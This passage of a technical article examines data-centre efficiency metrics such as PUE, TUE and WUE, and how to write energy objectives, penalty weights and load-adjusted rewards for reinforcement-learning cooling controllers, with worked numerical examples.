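| TUE of the same site | 2.67 | 2.33 |

One passage in the paper swaps the two data centres' ITUE values, but its table has them right. The efficient servers cut the site's total power from 5.28 to 4.64 MW, or 12 per cent, yet PUE gets worse. The example assumes that overhead stays at 1.98 MW even though the servers give off less heat, which exaggerates the rise in PUE. The server figures come from an unpublished Intel design model.

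Patterson and colleagues then estimated TUE for Jaguar, a supercomputer with 200 cabinets at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In January 2011 its switchboards delivered 5,260 kW on average, and the power supplies in the cabinets put out 4,210 kW. The electricity passed through two more conversion steps that had no meters. The team estimated the combined efficiency of these steps at 84 per cent, based on published descriptions of two supercomputers from other makers, and so calculated that 3,536 kW reached the components.

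ITUE = 5,260 / 3,536 = 1.49

TUE = 1.49 × 1.25 = 1.86

The 1.25 is the building's PUE. If the unmetered steps were 80 per cent efficient, TUE would be 1.95, and at 88 per cent it would be 1.77. The estimate also covers only one month, although the paper recommends that sites report all these ratios only as annual figures. The estimate usefully demonstrates the method but is too uncertain to detect a change of a few per cent, which is all a cooling controller is likely to achieve.

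Multiplying PUE by ITUE gives the correct TUE only if both use the same reading for IT energy. Suppose a site draws 1,300 kW in total, its UPS delivers 1,020 kW, the servers receive 1,000 kW and the components 900 kW. The TUE is 1,300/900, or 1.444. If an engineer calculates PUE from the UPS reading and ITUE from the server reading, the product is 1.416, because it omits the 20 kW lost between the UPS and the servers.

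### When extra leakage improves TUE

TUE is still a ratio, and its denominator, the power reaching the computing components, can grow without any increase in useful computing. A warmer chip leaks more current, for example, and the denominator includes that extra power. TUE improves whenever the site's total power rises by a smaller percentage than the component power.

In a hypothetical liquid-cooled hall, IT draws 1,000 kW, of which 950 kW reaches the components, and overhead draws another 100 kW. If the operator warms the coolant by 10 °C, IT power rises by 28 kW at the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, 0.28 per cent per degree. This example assumes that component power rises in proportion and that the cooling plant draws 20 kW less.

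| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Component power (kW) | 950 | 977 |
| IT power (kW) | 1,000 | 1,028 |
| Total power (kW) | 1,100 | 1,108 |
| PUE | 1.100 | 1.078 |
| TUE | 1.158 | 1.135 |

Both ratios improve while the hall uses 8 kW more. TUE corrects for server fans, which matter most in air-cooled rooms. In liquid-cooled halls the fans are small or absent, and leakage is the main reason server power rises with temperature. TUE therefore does much less there to prevent a controller's score from improving when total power rises, although people often recommend it for liquid cooling.

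Replacing parts can distort TUE in the other direction. Patterson and colleagues point out that lower-power processors or memory raise TUE if nothing else changes, because the denominator falls by a larger percentage than the total. A buyer who chose servers on TUE alone could reject the ones that use less electricity.

### How liquid cooling moves the boundary

Liquid cooling replaces server fans, which count as IT, with pumps, which usually count as overhead. In the earlier example, 15 kW of pumps replaced 40 kW of fans, and PUE rose from 1.300 to 1.328 although total power fell to 1,275 kW. If the components receive 900 kW throughout, TUE falls from 1.444 to 1.417, in proportion to total power.

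The position of the meter can also change PUE. Some coolant distribution units sit inside the rack and draw power from the same supply as the servers. If the IT meter is upstream of that supply, its reading includes the pumps' power. IT power is then 975 kW instead of 960 kW, and PUE is 1.308 instead of 1.328, although the equipment and its electricity use are the same. A specification should state whether each pump and fan counts as IT or facility load, and the operator should keep that classification through any refit.

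Malcolm Howe of Cundall, an engineering firm that advises data-centre owners, says in Data Center Dynamics that fans in servers and their power supplies take as much as 10 per cent of the power delivered to air-cooled IT equipment. In the same article, Jacqueline Davis of the Uptime Institute, an industry research body, argues that direct liquid cooling will make PUE much less useful. She reports that most such systems achieve a partial PUE (which counts only part of the overhead) of 1.02 to 1.03. At that level nearly all halls have similar scores, and the remaining differences are inside the rack.

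Jaguar shows how hard it can be to separate cooling energy from computing energy. A large fan in each cabinet blew air up through the electronics, and the heat boiled a refrigerant at the top. Forty-eight separate units then used chilled water to condense the refrigerant. These units drew power from the same switchboards as the cabinets, and the paper gives no separate figure for them. The paper reports both PUE and TUE for a liquid-cooled machine, but it has no air-cooled version to compare, so it can't show how much energy the liquid cooling saved.

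### Why useful work is hard to define

Useful work is the computing that a site completes to the required standard. Patterson and colleagues regard useful work divided by total energy as a much better measure than PUE, but they found no agreed way to count useful work. Most supercomputing centres run LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a large set of linear equations, but it represents only a small fraction of what their machines do. Hamilton doubts that a fully general measure will ever exist, because some workloads run on specialised chips and software ranges from well written to wasting most of the computing it uses. *TUE Team*, a web page by EE HPC WG, the working group behind TUE, also acknowledges the lack of a measure of useful work. A newer cluster could produce far more output for slightly more overhead and still have a worse TUE.

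The objective for a controller only has to compare a site with itself, so any count of work that is stable over the trial is enough, and a general measure is unnecessary. For AI training, this might be the number of training steps completed for a named model. For a service that answers users, it might be the number of requests completed within a time limit. The time limit has to be part of the count because a server that slows down when it gets hot might still finish every request, but too late.

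Many sites run several kinds of work at once. Combining them into one total requires weighting each kind, and a change in the mix can then look like a change in efficiency. It is safer to record each kind separately and compare periods with a similar mix.

Energy per unit of work also depends on how busy the site is. Suppose a site draws 1,300 kW when it completes 100 jobs an hour and 900 kW when it completes 50. Each job then takes 13 kWh in busy periods and 18 kWh in quiet ones, with no change in the cooling. An operator who compared a new controller's busy month with an old controller's quiet month would credit the new controller with a large saving that came from the heavier workload.

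### Water, reused heat and carbon

A cooling controller's objective should count water in litres and carbon dioxide emissions in kilograms, rather than use the common ratios. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, and carbon usage effectiveness is its carbon dioxide emissions per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. Like PUE, both improve when the servers waste electricity, because they are divided by IT energy. For example, a site that evaporates 1,800 litres an hour and draws 1,000 kW for IT has a WUE of 1.80. If the server fans speed up and IT power rises to 1,020 kW, WUE falls to 1.76 even though the site uses just as much water.

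The specification should also record water and energy separately. The ISO/IEC series to which the PUE standard belongs doesn't combine its indicators into an overall score, and there is no natural way to convert litres of water into kilowatt-hours. A specifier can put a price on each, or set a limit on one and minimise the other, but should be open about the prices or limit chosen.

Water belongs in the objective when the controller can use more of it to save electricity, as it can with cooling towers and misting systems. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kWh of heat. If switching from dry to evaporative cooling saves 60 kW and uses 1,800 litres an hour, the site uses 30 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour it saves. That may be worthwhile beside a large river but not in a drought, and a controller scored only on electricity would make the switch in both places. At a site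 with dry coolers and no misting, the controller has no effect on water use, so the objective can omit it.

Reused heat needs more care, because crediting it weakens the incentive to avoid waste. Hamilton wanted operators to take this credit and aim for a PUE below 1.0. In his example, a site with a PUE of 1.2 recovers heat equal to 30 per cent of its IT energy and scores 0.90. With the same credit, an extra kilowatt drawn by a server adds only 0.7 kW to the site's counted power. The heat is also worth less than the electricity that produced it, because it is only lukewarm and few buyers want it in summer.

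The objective should count exported heat when someone is buying it and the controller affects its amount or temperature. The credit should equal the energy the buyer no longer has to use, and the site's total should include the energy used by the pumps and heat pumps that deliver the heat. The new PUE standard adds a requirement covering the electricity a site needs to export other forms of energy. German law sets minimum shares for reuse, starting at 10 per cent for data centres opening from July 2026, and the pending bill would add exemptions. A controller at a site covered by the law can treat the required share as a minimum to meet instead of maximising reuse.

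Carbon emissions depend on when the site uses electricity as well as how much. If a controller changes only the amount, saving energy almost always cuts carbon too, and a separate carbon term adds little. If it can move consumption from one hour to another with batteries, stored cooling or deferred computing, the objective needs the grid's emission rate for each hour, which annual certificates cannot provide. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (IO+, 2026) describes how a site that runs on coal or gas power at night could still claim a green label by buying enough renewable certificates over the year. A new setpoint doesn't alter those purchases, so a carbon score based on them would not measure the effect of the controller's actions.

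### Where to put the meters

Total site energy can differ from the energy on the utility bill. *Recommendations for Measuring and Reporting Overall Data Center Efficiency* (2011), by a task force that included The Green Grid, ASHRAE and US government agencies, has operators add up every kind of energy that enters the site. Otherwise, a data centre that buys chilled water from a district network would appear to need no refrigeration. The task force multiplies each unit of district chilled water by 0.31, based on the raw fuel needed to supply it compared with electricity. It counts solar power used on site like any other electricity, so panels don't improve PUE. A controller's objective needs to count solar power the same way, because a score based only on grid imports would improve whenever the panels produced more power.

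| Where to meter | What the readings give |
|---|---|
| Every utility feed, on-site generator, solar array, battery and export connection | Total site electricity |
| Purchased chilled water, gas and fuel | Energy that bypasses the electricity meters |
| UPS input and output | UPS losses |
| Distribution unit outputs and rack supplies | Distribution losses and IT power |
| Chillers, towers, room fans, pumps and coolant distribution units, each separately | How the cooling load changes |
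| A sample of each server model | Fan speed, chip temperature, component power |

The site total is the essential measurement for the score, and the others help an engineer find out why the score changed. For PUE, the task force accepts IT readings at the UPS output as a minimum, but ranks readings at the distribution units as more accurate and readings at the equipment itself as the most accurate. If room air units or other cooling equipment draw power from the same UPS as the servers, the operator has to meter their consumption and subtract it from the UPS reading. The proposed EU rules would also move the IT measurement closer to the equipment.

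All the meters should share one clock. If IT power jumps from 1,000 to 1,200 kW and the IT meter's clock runs five minutes fast, then for five minutes the site total includes 200 kW that is missing from the IT reading, and the overhead appears to grow by almost 17 kWh. Meters that record cumulative energy are better than meters that report instantaneous power, because the difference between two readings includes all the energy used between them.

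When a controller raises the supply-air temperature, the room's air, water and metal absorb some heat as they warm up, so the chiller works less until their temperatures settle. Anyone who stops measuring before then will mistake postponed cooling for a saving by the controller. The measurement should run until temperatures are steady or cover a full cycle of warming and cooling.

Few sites meter server fans directly, but many servers report fan speed. To estimate fan power from speed, an engineer can put one server of each model on a test supply, hold its computing load constant, warm the incoming air in steps and fit a curve of fan power against speed. The curve is useful because fan power only approximately follows the cube of speed. If a server's fans draw 60 W at full speed, a cube law gives 7.5 W at half speed, while an exponent of 2.5 gives 10.6 W. Across 3,000 servers, the difference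 is more than 9 kW. Hamilton's method for component power is to clamp an ammeter around each conductor that supplies the circuit board, leave out the fans and subtract the voltage regulators' losses using the manufacturer's efficiency figure. An objective based on total site energy doesn't depend on either estimate, because the site meter already includes fan power.

The submeter readings and the known losses should add up to the site total. If the site meter reads 1,300 kW and the submeters and losses total 1,290 kW, then 10 kW is unaccounted for. An engineer should plot that gap over several weeks. A constant gap probably means a small unmetered load, such as lighting. A gap that grows with the computing load suggests that a submeter reads low by a constant percentage or that the loss estimates are too low. A sudden step in the gap often follows electrical work. The most serious case is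 a gap that changes when the controller changes a setpoint, because the controller is then affecting an unmetered load. The check covers only electricity, so it will not reveal a chilled-water supply that was left out of the count.

### Looking for a 1 per cent saving with 1 per cent meters

Suppose a controller cuts a site's power by 1 per cent, from 1,300 to 1,287 kW, for the same computing and weather. The site meter is accurate to within 1 per cent, so a single reading could be wrong by 13 kW, the same size as the saving. Whether the meter can still show the saving depends on how its error varies between readings.

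| Meter error | Reading before (kW) | Reading after (kW) | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300.0 | 1,287.0 | 1.0% |
| 1% high throughout | 1,313.0 | 1,299.9 | 1.0% |
| None at first, later 0.5% high | 1,300.0 | 1,293.4 | 0.5% |
| None at first, later 1% high | 1,300.0 | 1,299.9 | 0.0% |
| None at first, later 1% low | 1,300.0 | 1,274.1 | 2.0% |
| Two meters: 1% high before, 1% low after | 1,313.0 | 1,274.1 | 3.0% |

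A constant bias of 1 per cent changes both readings in the same proportion, so the percentage saving stays the same and the absolute saving is wrong by only about 0.1 kW. Drift between the readings can hide the saving or double it. Swapping the meter partway through can be even worse. All the errors in the table are within the meters' rated accuracy.

Measuring for longer averages out random noise but not drift. An operator can reduce the effect of drift on the comparison by alternating the two controllers over short periods, which a live trial needs anyway because weather and load vary from day to day. A meter that drifts steadily by 1 per cent a year changes by less than 0.003 per cent from one day to the next. A second meter on the same supply also helps, because a change in the ratio of the two readings shows that at least one meter has drifted.

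Even a bias that looks constant may not cancel completely. Sensors that measure current tend to be less accurate at low loads, so a chiller's submeter may have one error at 200 kW and another at 60 kW. A meter's error can also vary with the surrounding temperature. If one controller keeps the meter's room warmer than the other does, the error will change at every swap, and alternating the controllers won't remove it. The operator should move that meter or test it at both temperatures before the trial starts.

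## Writing the objective for a cooling controller

A site meter shows total power at one moment. To turn that reading into an objective, the specifier has to state the period over which to add it up and the limits the controller must respect while it lowers the sum. Suppose a controller picks new settings N times, at intervals of Δ hours. Its full-balance objective is to minimise

E = Δ × [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(N)]

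while satisfying these limits at every step t:

- T(i,t) ≤ T_max at every inlet i
- H_min ≤ H(t) ≤ H_max
- u_min ≤ u(t) ≤ u_max, and |u(t) − u(t−1)| ≤ r
- W(t) ≥ D(t)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E | Site energy over the whole period | 31,200 kWh |
| P(t) | Average total site power during step t, within the chosen boundary | 1,300 kW |
| Δ, N | Length of a step, number of steps | 1/12 hour, 288 steps (one day) |
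| T(i,t), T_max | Temperature at inlet i, and its limit | 27 °C |
| H(t), H_min, H_max | Humidity of the supply air, and its limits | From the equipment makers |
| u(t), u_min, u_max | The controller's setting, and its permitted range | Supply air at 18 to 26 °C |
| r | Largest permitted change in one step | 0.5 °C |
| W(t), D(t) | Work completed on time, and work due | Requests answered within the time limit |

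Comparing two policies is fair only if both face the same computing demand and weather. Nobody knows tomorrow's load, so training minimises the average of E over many recorded or simulated days.

The temperature limit applies to each inlet separately because an acceptable average can hide a hot inlet. Inlets at 24 °C and 30 °C, for example, average 27 °C. The limit also stands in for hardware wear, which the energy total leaves out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites an ASHRAE estimate that equipment fails 1.61 times as often at 37.5 °C as at 20 °C. Disks with an annual failure rate of 1.25 per cent at 20 °C would therefore have a rate of about 2 per cent at 37.5 °C. The paper's controller serves a test room in the tropics that takes in outside air, where humidity matters as much as temperature. The filters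 let fine particles and corrosive gases through, and above about 65 per cent relative humidity many of these contaminants absorb moisture and corrode the circuit boards.

Without the service limit, a controller could lower E by overheating the servers until they slowed down, because a slowed server draws less power. Le and colleagues benchmarked processors, disks and memory for 1,235 hours and found no slowdown with supply air at up to 37 °C, as long as enough air flowed. The limit would rarely matter on such servers, but an operator with newer or denser hardware would have to repeat the test.

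The objective also needs a condition for the end of the period, because otherwise cooling postponed past it would count as a saving. Suppose a chilled-water loop holds 50 cubic metres and the controller lets it warm by 3 °C in the last hour. The water absorbs 174 kWh of heat. If the chiller moves 5 kWh of heat for each kWh of electricity, the controller appears to save 35 kWh, or 2.7 per cent of what a 1,300 kW site uses in an hour. The objective should either penalise extra heat left in the plant at step N or cover at least a day, when 35 kWh would be about 0.1 per cent of the site's electricity use.

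In reinforcement learning, the discount factor can unintentionally shorten the period over which the agent optimises. Le and colleagues trained two agents that act every minute, one with a discount factor of 0.99 and the other with 0.5. At 0.5, a reward ten minutes away counts for about a thousandth of its value. This does little harm in their simulator, which assumes that the room settles within each minute. On a real site where racks take ten minutes to heat up, the agent with the lower discount factor would give almost no weight to the harm from a setting that was too warm.

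### Hard limits and penalty weights

A hard limit rules out any action that would break it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, unlike model-predictive control, has only the reward to work with, so engineers usually turn each limit into a penalty. With one temperature limit, the reward becomes

reward(t) = −P(t) − w × X(t)

where X(t) is the number of degrees by which the warmest inlet exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. The weight w is in kilowatts per degree. It is an exchange rate, which sets how much power the controller must save to justify one degree of overheating.

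The table shows how much depends on this number. The site is invented and has a limit of 27 °C. Its total power falls as the air gets warmer, but by less with each degree. The warmest inlet is 3 °C hotter than expected 1 per cent of the time. The last three columns give average power plus average penalty, and the controller picks the lowest figure.

| Expected warmest inlet | Total power (kW) | Score, w = 1.5 | Score, w = 5 | Score, w = 1,000 |
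|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 1,311 | 1,311.0 | 1,311.0 | 1,311 |
| 25 °C | 1,305 | 1,305.0 | 1,305.1 | 1,315 |
| 26 °C | 1,300 | 1,300.0 | 1,300.1 | 1,320 |
| 27 °C | 1,296 | 1,296.0 | 1,296.2 | 1,326 |
| 28 °C | 1,293 | 1,294.5 | 1,298.2 | 2,323 |
| 29 °C | 1,291 | 1,294.0 | 1,301.2 | 3,321 |
| 30 °C | 1,290 | 1,294.5 | 1,305.2 | 4,320 |

With any weight between 3 and 400, the controller runs the room at 27 °C. With a weight of 1.5, it runs the room at 29 °C, which saves 5 kW but breaks the limit almost all the time. With a weight of 1,000, it cools the room to 24 °C and uses 15 kW more, just to avoid the rare hot spells.

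The lower end of that range depends on the plant and the weather, because the weight has to exceed the most power that one degree of overheating can save. Here the largest saving is 3 kW, between 27 and 28 °C. If an extra degree let the operator turn off a chiller and save 60 kW on some days, a weight of 5 would be far too low on those days. An engineer should therefore calculate the largest possible saving per degree over the whole year before choosing the weight.

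Le and colleagues' first agent gained little by obeying the temperature limit. It was penalised 2 for each degree above the limit and 2 for each unit of excess humidity. By the paper's formula for the cooling coil, cooling the air by one more degree at the highest airflow the agent could choose takes about 1.7 kW. If the program measures power in kilowatts, the unit used in the paper's results, the agent's net gain from avoiding a degree of overheating was equivalent to only 0.3 kW. With a coil about a fifth less efficient, the agent would have gained by letting the room overheat.

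Leaving out the temperature penalty is riskier. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated test environment based on the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One learned agent controls the cooling towers, and its reward, as printed in the paper, is the negative of the towers' power, with no temperature term. In one experiment, this agent replaced the rule-based tower control, while the server cabinets kept theirs. Average tower power fell from 237 to 208 kW, but the share of time that groups of servers spent between 20 and 40 °C also fell, from 77 to 45 per cent.

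The servers outside that range were probably too hot rather than below 20 °C, because the cabinets' own reward, which falls as they get hotter, also dropped sharply. When Naug and colleagues trained the same agent with a different learning algorithm, tower power rose to 246 kW and the time in range improved slightly. A missing penalty thus lets a controller save energy by allowing temperatures to rise, but whether it does so also depends on how it was trained.

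Training can also adjust the weight. Le and colleagues' second agent starts with weights of zero. At each step, the program raises the temperature weight if the average supply temperature over the last 50 minutes is above the limit and lowers it if the average is below. It adjusts the humidity weight in the same way. This agent broke the limits less often than the one with fixed weights, and it also used less cooling power when the limits were loose. But the two agents had different discount factors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adjustable weights.

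The averaging lets cool minutes offset hot ones. If the room spends 25 minutes at 30 °C and 25 minutes at 34 °C, the average is 32 °C. With a limit of 32 °C, the weight would not rise, although the room was 2 °C too hot half the time. Averaging only the excess over the limit, with cooler minutes counted as zero, would avoid this.

Hard limits have difficulties too. With limits of 32 °C and 65 per cent humidity, all three controllers that Le and colleagues compared, including one with fixed rules, met the humidity limit on average but not the temperature limit. There may be hours when no setting can meet both. The coil in their model removes no moisture, so outside air at 30 °C and 80 per cent humidity has to warm to almost 34 °C before its relative humidity falls to 65 per cent. A search with two hard limits would find no permitted action in such an hour, so the specification has to state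 which limit to relax first.

The search can also be too slow. In earlier work by the same team, model-predictive control met the limits with the least cooling power, but it took 573 seconds on a workstation to choose settings for the next minute, while the trained policy took 0.014 seconds.

At most sites, it is best to use both a hard limit and a penalty. A separate rule outside the learned policy enforces the hard limit, for example by returning the room to a safe setpoint when any inlet reaches 27 °C. The penalty in the reward starts lower, perhaps at 26 °C, so that the policy learns to avoid triggering the rule. The reward should still count the power used while the rule is active, or the policy could learn to rely on it.

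### What published rewards count

*Reinforcement learning for data center energy efficiency optimization* (Kahil, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies of reinforcement learning for cooling and computing equipment. It found no standard way of reporting energy improvements and a lack of real-time validation. A reported percentage saving therefore means little unless the reader knows which loads it covers. The five designs in the table show how much rewards can differ, but they are too few to show how common each kind is.

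| Design | Energy counted | Limits counted | Absent from the printed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's EnergyPlus testbed | Whole-building power | Distance of each zone from 23.5 °C, with an extra penalty outside 23–24 °C | Humidity, individual server inlets |
| Tropical free-cooling controller | Room fans and cooling coil | Supply temperature and humidity above their limits | IT power |
| PyDCM | "Total cooling energy" in one passage, "total energy consumption" in another | None stated | No formula printed |
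| LC-Opt | Cooling-tower power, for the tower agent only | Server temperatures, for the cabinet agent only | Pump power, IT power |
| DCoPilot | IT, chiller, room-unit and pump power | Distance from a target temperature | Tower fans, electrical losses |

IBM's reward comes closest to the full balance. Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, trained a program to control a two-zone data centre in EnergyPlus, a building simulator. Their best policy cut average total power by 22 per cent compared with the simulator's built-in controller, from 126.2 to 98.3 kW. It was trained on weather from three American cities and tested on those and two others, and it kept 99.6 per cent of zone temperatures between 22 and 25 °C. A policy trained with the same reward on San Francisco weather alone saved 19 per cent, but temperatures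 varied widely in three of the five cities. Even a sound reward may not keep temperatures steady if the training data leave out conditions that the controller will meet.

The temperature part of this reward peaks at 23.5 °C and falls away on both sides in a bell curve, with a straight-line penalty added outside 23–24 °C. The printed formula has the wrong sign on the bell curve, which would penalise the controller for reaching the target, but the paper's description makes the intention clear. With the intended sign and the published weights, a zone drifting from 23.5 to 24.5 °C lowers the reward as much as the building drawing an extra 44 kW. The next degree of drift is equivalent to another 57 kW, but going from 3 to 4 °C off target is equivalent to only 11 kW because the bell curve has flattened out. The controller therefore has less incentive to correct a zone that is already far too hot.

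Forty-four kilowatts is more than a third of the building's power draw, so this controller could hardly ever gain by leaving 23.5 °C. It can find a way to reach that target using less power, but it can't search for a better temperature. The temperature that minimises total power changes with the plant and the weather, so a specifier who wants the controller to find it should set an upper limit instead of a target.

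The tropical controller's reward includes only the power used by the room fans and the cooling coil. Its simulator also predicts IT power, partly from the airflow that the controller sets, because moving air pushes on the blades of the server fans. The controller's actions can therefore change a load that the reward leaves out. Adding IT power to the reward would only partly fix this. The model predicts IT power from recent IT readings and airflow, without the supply temperature, so it can't directly predict how much faster the server fans would turn at 37 °C than at 25 °C. It is also less accurate than the room-fan model, with a typical error of 0.66 kW compared with 0.08 kW, and one degree of cooling takes at most about 1.7 kW.

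The missing load could be large under warm limits such as 35 or 40 °C. By the Green Grid's upper figure, servers draw 20 per cent more power at the top of their temperature range than at 20 °C. Servers that draw 30 kW at 20 °C would therefore draw an extra 6 kW at the top of their range.

The PyDCM simulator calculates processor and server-fan power from the inlet temperature and the load, so it can represent the trade-off between server power and cooling. It is less clear which goal its learned controller pursued. *PyDCM* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2023) gives the goal as minimising total cooling energy "and hence the carbon footprint", and reports an 8 per cent cut in energy use and emissions. Lower cooling energy reduces the footprint only if a rise in server power doesn't cancel the saving. *A Configurable Pythonic Data Center Model for Sustainable Cooling and ML Integration* (Naug,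 Guillen and colleagues, 2024) repeats the sentence but describes its trained controller as minimising total energy consumption. It reports savings of 7.36 per cent in energy and 7.23 per cent in carbon against a controller that follows standard ASHRAE rules. The two goals could lead to different setpoints in this simulator, so anyone who wants to build on these figures should check the reward in the code.

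LC-Opt splits the objective between its agents. The cabinet agent sets the coolant's temperature and flow, and its printed reward is the servers' temperatures with a minus sign. This reward keeps rising as the servers get colder, even well below any limit. It also treats one server group at 45 °C and another at 25 °C the same as two at 35 °C. Neither agent's printed reward includes pump power, although the cabinet agent sets the pumps' flow. The printed formulas can only give negative rewards at ordinary temperatures, but the reported rewards are positive, so the program must differ from the formulas in some way.

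Despite this, Naug and colleagues' best design cut tower power by 13 per cent compared with the rule-based controller and kept server groups in the desired range for 96 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. The simulation can't show whether total power fell by as much, because it treats heat from the servers as a fixed input. Warmer coolant therefore never raises server power in the simulation, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a rise of 0.28 per cent per degree on a real server. Adding IT power to the reward would not help, because it would be the same under every policy. A full-balance objective works only in a simulator where server power responds to temperature.

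### Scale and clipping in DCoPilot's reward

*DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward. An operator describes the aim in words, the model proposes several reward programs, and the system trains policies with each one under the most extreme conditions expected. The language model then uses the results to improve the programs, and the system keeps the best one. A second network produces a suitable policy whenever the temperature limit or the number of servers changes.

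The paper prints one of these rewards, for a room with a single cooling unit. In symbols, it is

reward = 1 − |T − T_target| / 5 − 0.5 × P / 100,000

where T is the room's air temperature and P is the sum of IT, chiller, room-unit and pump power. If the result is below −1 or above 1, the program replaces it with −1 or 1. This is clipping, which engineers use to stop a few extreme values from disrupting training. The stated aim for this room concerned only the power of the cooling equipment, so the language model made the reward more complete than the request by including IT power.

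The listing gives no unit for power. Watts are the likely choice, because IBM's testbed divides by the same 100,000 and its simulator reports watts. If P were in kilowatts, a room drawing 130 kW would lose less than a thousandth of a point, and power would have practically no effect on training. With P in watts, the rewards are:

| Total power | On target | 2 °C off target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 0.50 | 0.10 |
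| 300 kW | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| 400 kW | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 700 kW | −1.00 | −1.00 |

When the temperature is on target, the reward reaches −1 at 400 kW and stays there at higher power, so a cut from 700 to 600 kW does not change it. Above 400 kW, a room 10 °C too hot also gets the same reward as one on target. When the temperature is off target, the flat region begins at a lower power, such as 320 kW for an error of 2 °C.

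Clipping probably did no harm in these tests, though that depends on the size of the simulated rooms. Li and colleagues mention rooms with loads of 80 and 120 kW as examples for training. At DCoPilot's average PUE of 1.63 in this group of tests, those rooms would draw about 130 and 196 kW in total, well within the range where the reward still varies. Elsewhere, to explain how adding servers changes a site, they describe a heat load that grows from 700 to 900 kW, at which every reward would be −1. But DCoPilot's policies kept the room within 0.01 °C of the permitted band on average, which they could hardly have learned from a constant reward. An operator who copied the formula to a 1,300 kW site would get a controller that learned nothing, because its reward would always be −1.

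The balance between the terms is worth checking even for a small room. Being one degree off target carries a penalty of 0.2, the same as 40 kW of extra power. A room that draws 130 kW in total at a PUE of 1.63 has an overhead of about 50 kW, so the controller would have to eliminate most of that overhead to offset the penalty for one degree. Like IBM's reward, this one mostly trains the controller to hold a target.

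For another site that usually draws 1,300 kW, an engineer could remove the constant 1 from the formula and replace the power term with (1,300 − P)/100, where P is the power in kilowatts. With the temperature on target, the reward would then be zero at the usual draw, and a saving of 10 kW would add 0.1 as long as power stayed within 100 kW of that level. A site whose load varies more would need a larger divisor. The temperature weight would also need to change. The engineer should then log how often clipping occurs during training, because a reward that stays at −1 for long periods is easy to mistake for a sign that the controller has finished learning.

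Li and colleagues scored the finished policies by PUE and, separately, by how far the temperature strayed outside its band. In the single-unit room, a language model that chose the settings directly reached a PUE of 1.60, better than DCoPilot's 1.63, but was outside the band by an average of 5.9 °C. The researchers acknowledge that DCoPilot's limits are only soft, since the training reward encourages the policy to respect them but nothing enforces them during operation.

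### Finding a small saving under a large load

The drawback of total power as a reward is that most of its variation comes from the computing load, which the cooling controller doesn't choose. Suppose a setpoint one degree warmer saves 5 kW, while changes in load make total power vary with a standard deviation of 100 kW. If an engineer averages n independent readings at each setpoint, the standard error of the difference is 100 × √(2/n) kW. Reducing it to 2.5 kW, half the size of the effect, takes 3,200 readings at each setpoint, or 11 days per setpoint at one reading every five minutes. Consecutive readings are correlated, so the real figure is higher. A learning program faces the same noise, and may attribute to the setpoint a drop in power caused by a computing job ending.

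Dividing by IT power would remove much of this variation, but the result is PUE, which has the fault that total power was meant to avoid. In a simulator, the engineer can run the same hour of load and weather twice, once with each setpoint, and compare the totals, so that the load cancels out exactly.

On a live site, the usual remedy is to subtract B(t), the power predicted for the current load, from P(t), so the reward becomes −[P(t) − B(t)]. If the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 10 kW, 32 readings per setpoint are enough instead of 3,200. As long as the controller can't influence B(t), subtracting it doesn't change which action is best, because it changes the reward for every action available at that moment by the same amount.

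That condition is easy to break. In the earlier example, server fan power rises from 40 to 88 kW as the inlet warms from 25 to 33 °C, while cooling power falls from 200 to 168 kW. The warmer setting uses 16 kW more for the same computing. Now suppose the computing load is 100 kW lower during the warm reading.

| | At 25 °C (kW) | At 33 °C (kW) | Change (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server fans | 40 | 88 | +48 |
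| Rest of the IT equipment | 960 | 860 | −100 |
| Cooling | 200 | 168 | −32 |
| Other overhead | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total site power | 1,300 | 1,216 | −84 |
| IT power predicted from the workload, with the inlet fixed at 25 °C | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| Total minus this prediction | 300 | 316 | +16 |
| IT power predicted from the workload and the actual inlet temperature | 1,000 | 948 | −52 |
| Total minus this prediction | 300 | 268 | −32 |

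The unadjusted total makes the warm setting look 84 kW better. Subtracting a prediction that assumes a 25 °C inlet gives a reward that shows the true increase of 16 kW. A prediction that uses the actual inlet temperature is more accurate, but it gives the wrong reward because it includes the extra 48 kW of fan power, which is then subtracted along with the load. This leaves only the 32 kW cooling saving, so the reward is again a cooling-only score.

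An engineer can include temperature when fitting the model, which helps to separate the effect of the load from that of the fans. The important step is to fix the temperature at a reference value, such as 25 °C, when calculating B(t) afterwards, whatever the actual inlet temperature is.

The example assumes that cooling power does not depend on the load. In a real plant, 100 kW less heat might cut cooling power by about 20 kW, which is more than the effect in question. B(t) should therefore predict the power of the whole site from the workload and the weather, with the controller's settings fixed at their reference values.

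Using recent IT power as an input to a load-adjusted reward would bring the fan response back into the prediction, even though it predicts the next reading very well. The tropical controller's IT model uses the last ten one-minute readings, which suits its purpose of simulating the room. In a load-adjusted reward, all ten readings would include the faster fans' extra power ten minutes after the room had warmed up, and the reward would stop counting it. Refitting the model every month on the newest data has the same effect more slowly, as the model comes to predict the fans' higher power.

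Better inputs come from outside the cooling system, such as the number of requests received or the jobs scheduled to run. Processor utilisation is less safe, because a processor that slows down when hot stays busy for longer. If the controller can also delay work or cap server power, it can influence even these inputs, and the objective needs further terms for the work itself.

Errors in the prediction matter most when they vary with the load. Suppose B(t) is 2 per cent too high whenever IT power is near 900 kW and accurate near 1,000 kW. If the controller tries warm settings mainly at night, when the load is light, the error makes them look 18 kW better than they are, which is enough to turn the example's true 16 kW loss into an apparent saving. Trying both settings at every level of load prevents this, because the error then affects both equally.

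## Scoring power caps, batteries and shifted work

Some controllers can adjust the cooling and also slow the processors, postpone jobs or charge a battery. Total power over the next few minutes is a poor score for them, because they can lower it by leaving work undone or by using battery power bought earlier.

### A power cap that uses more energy

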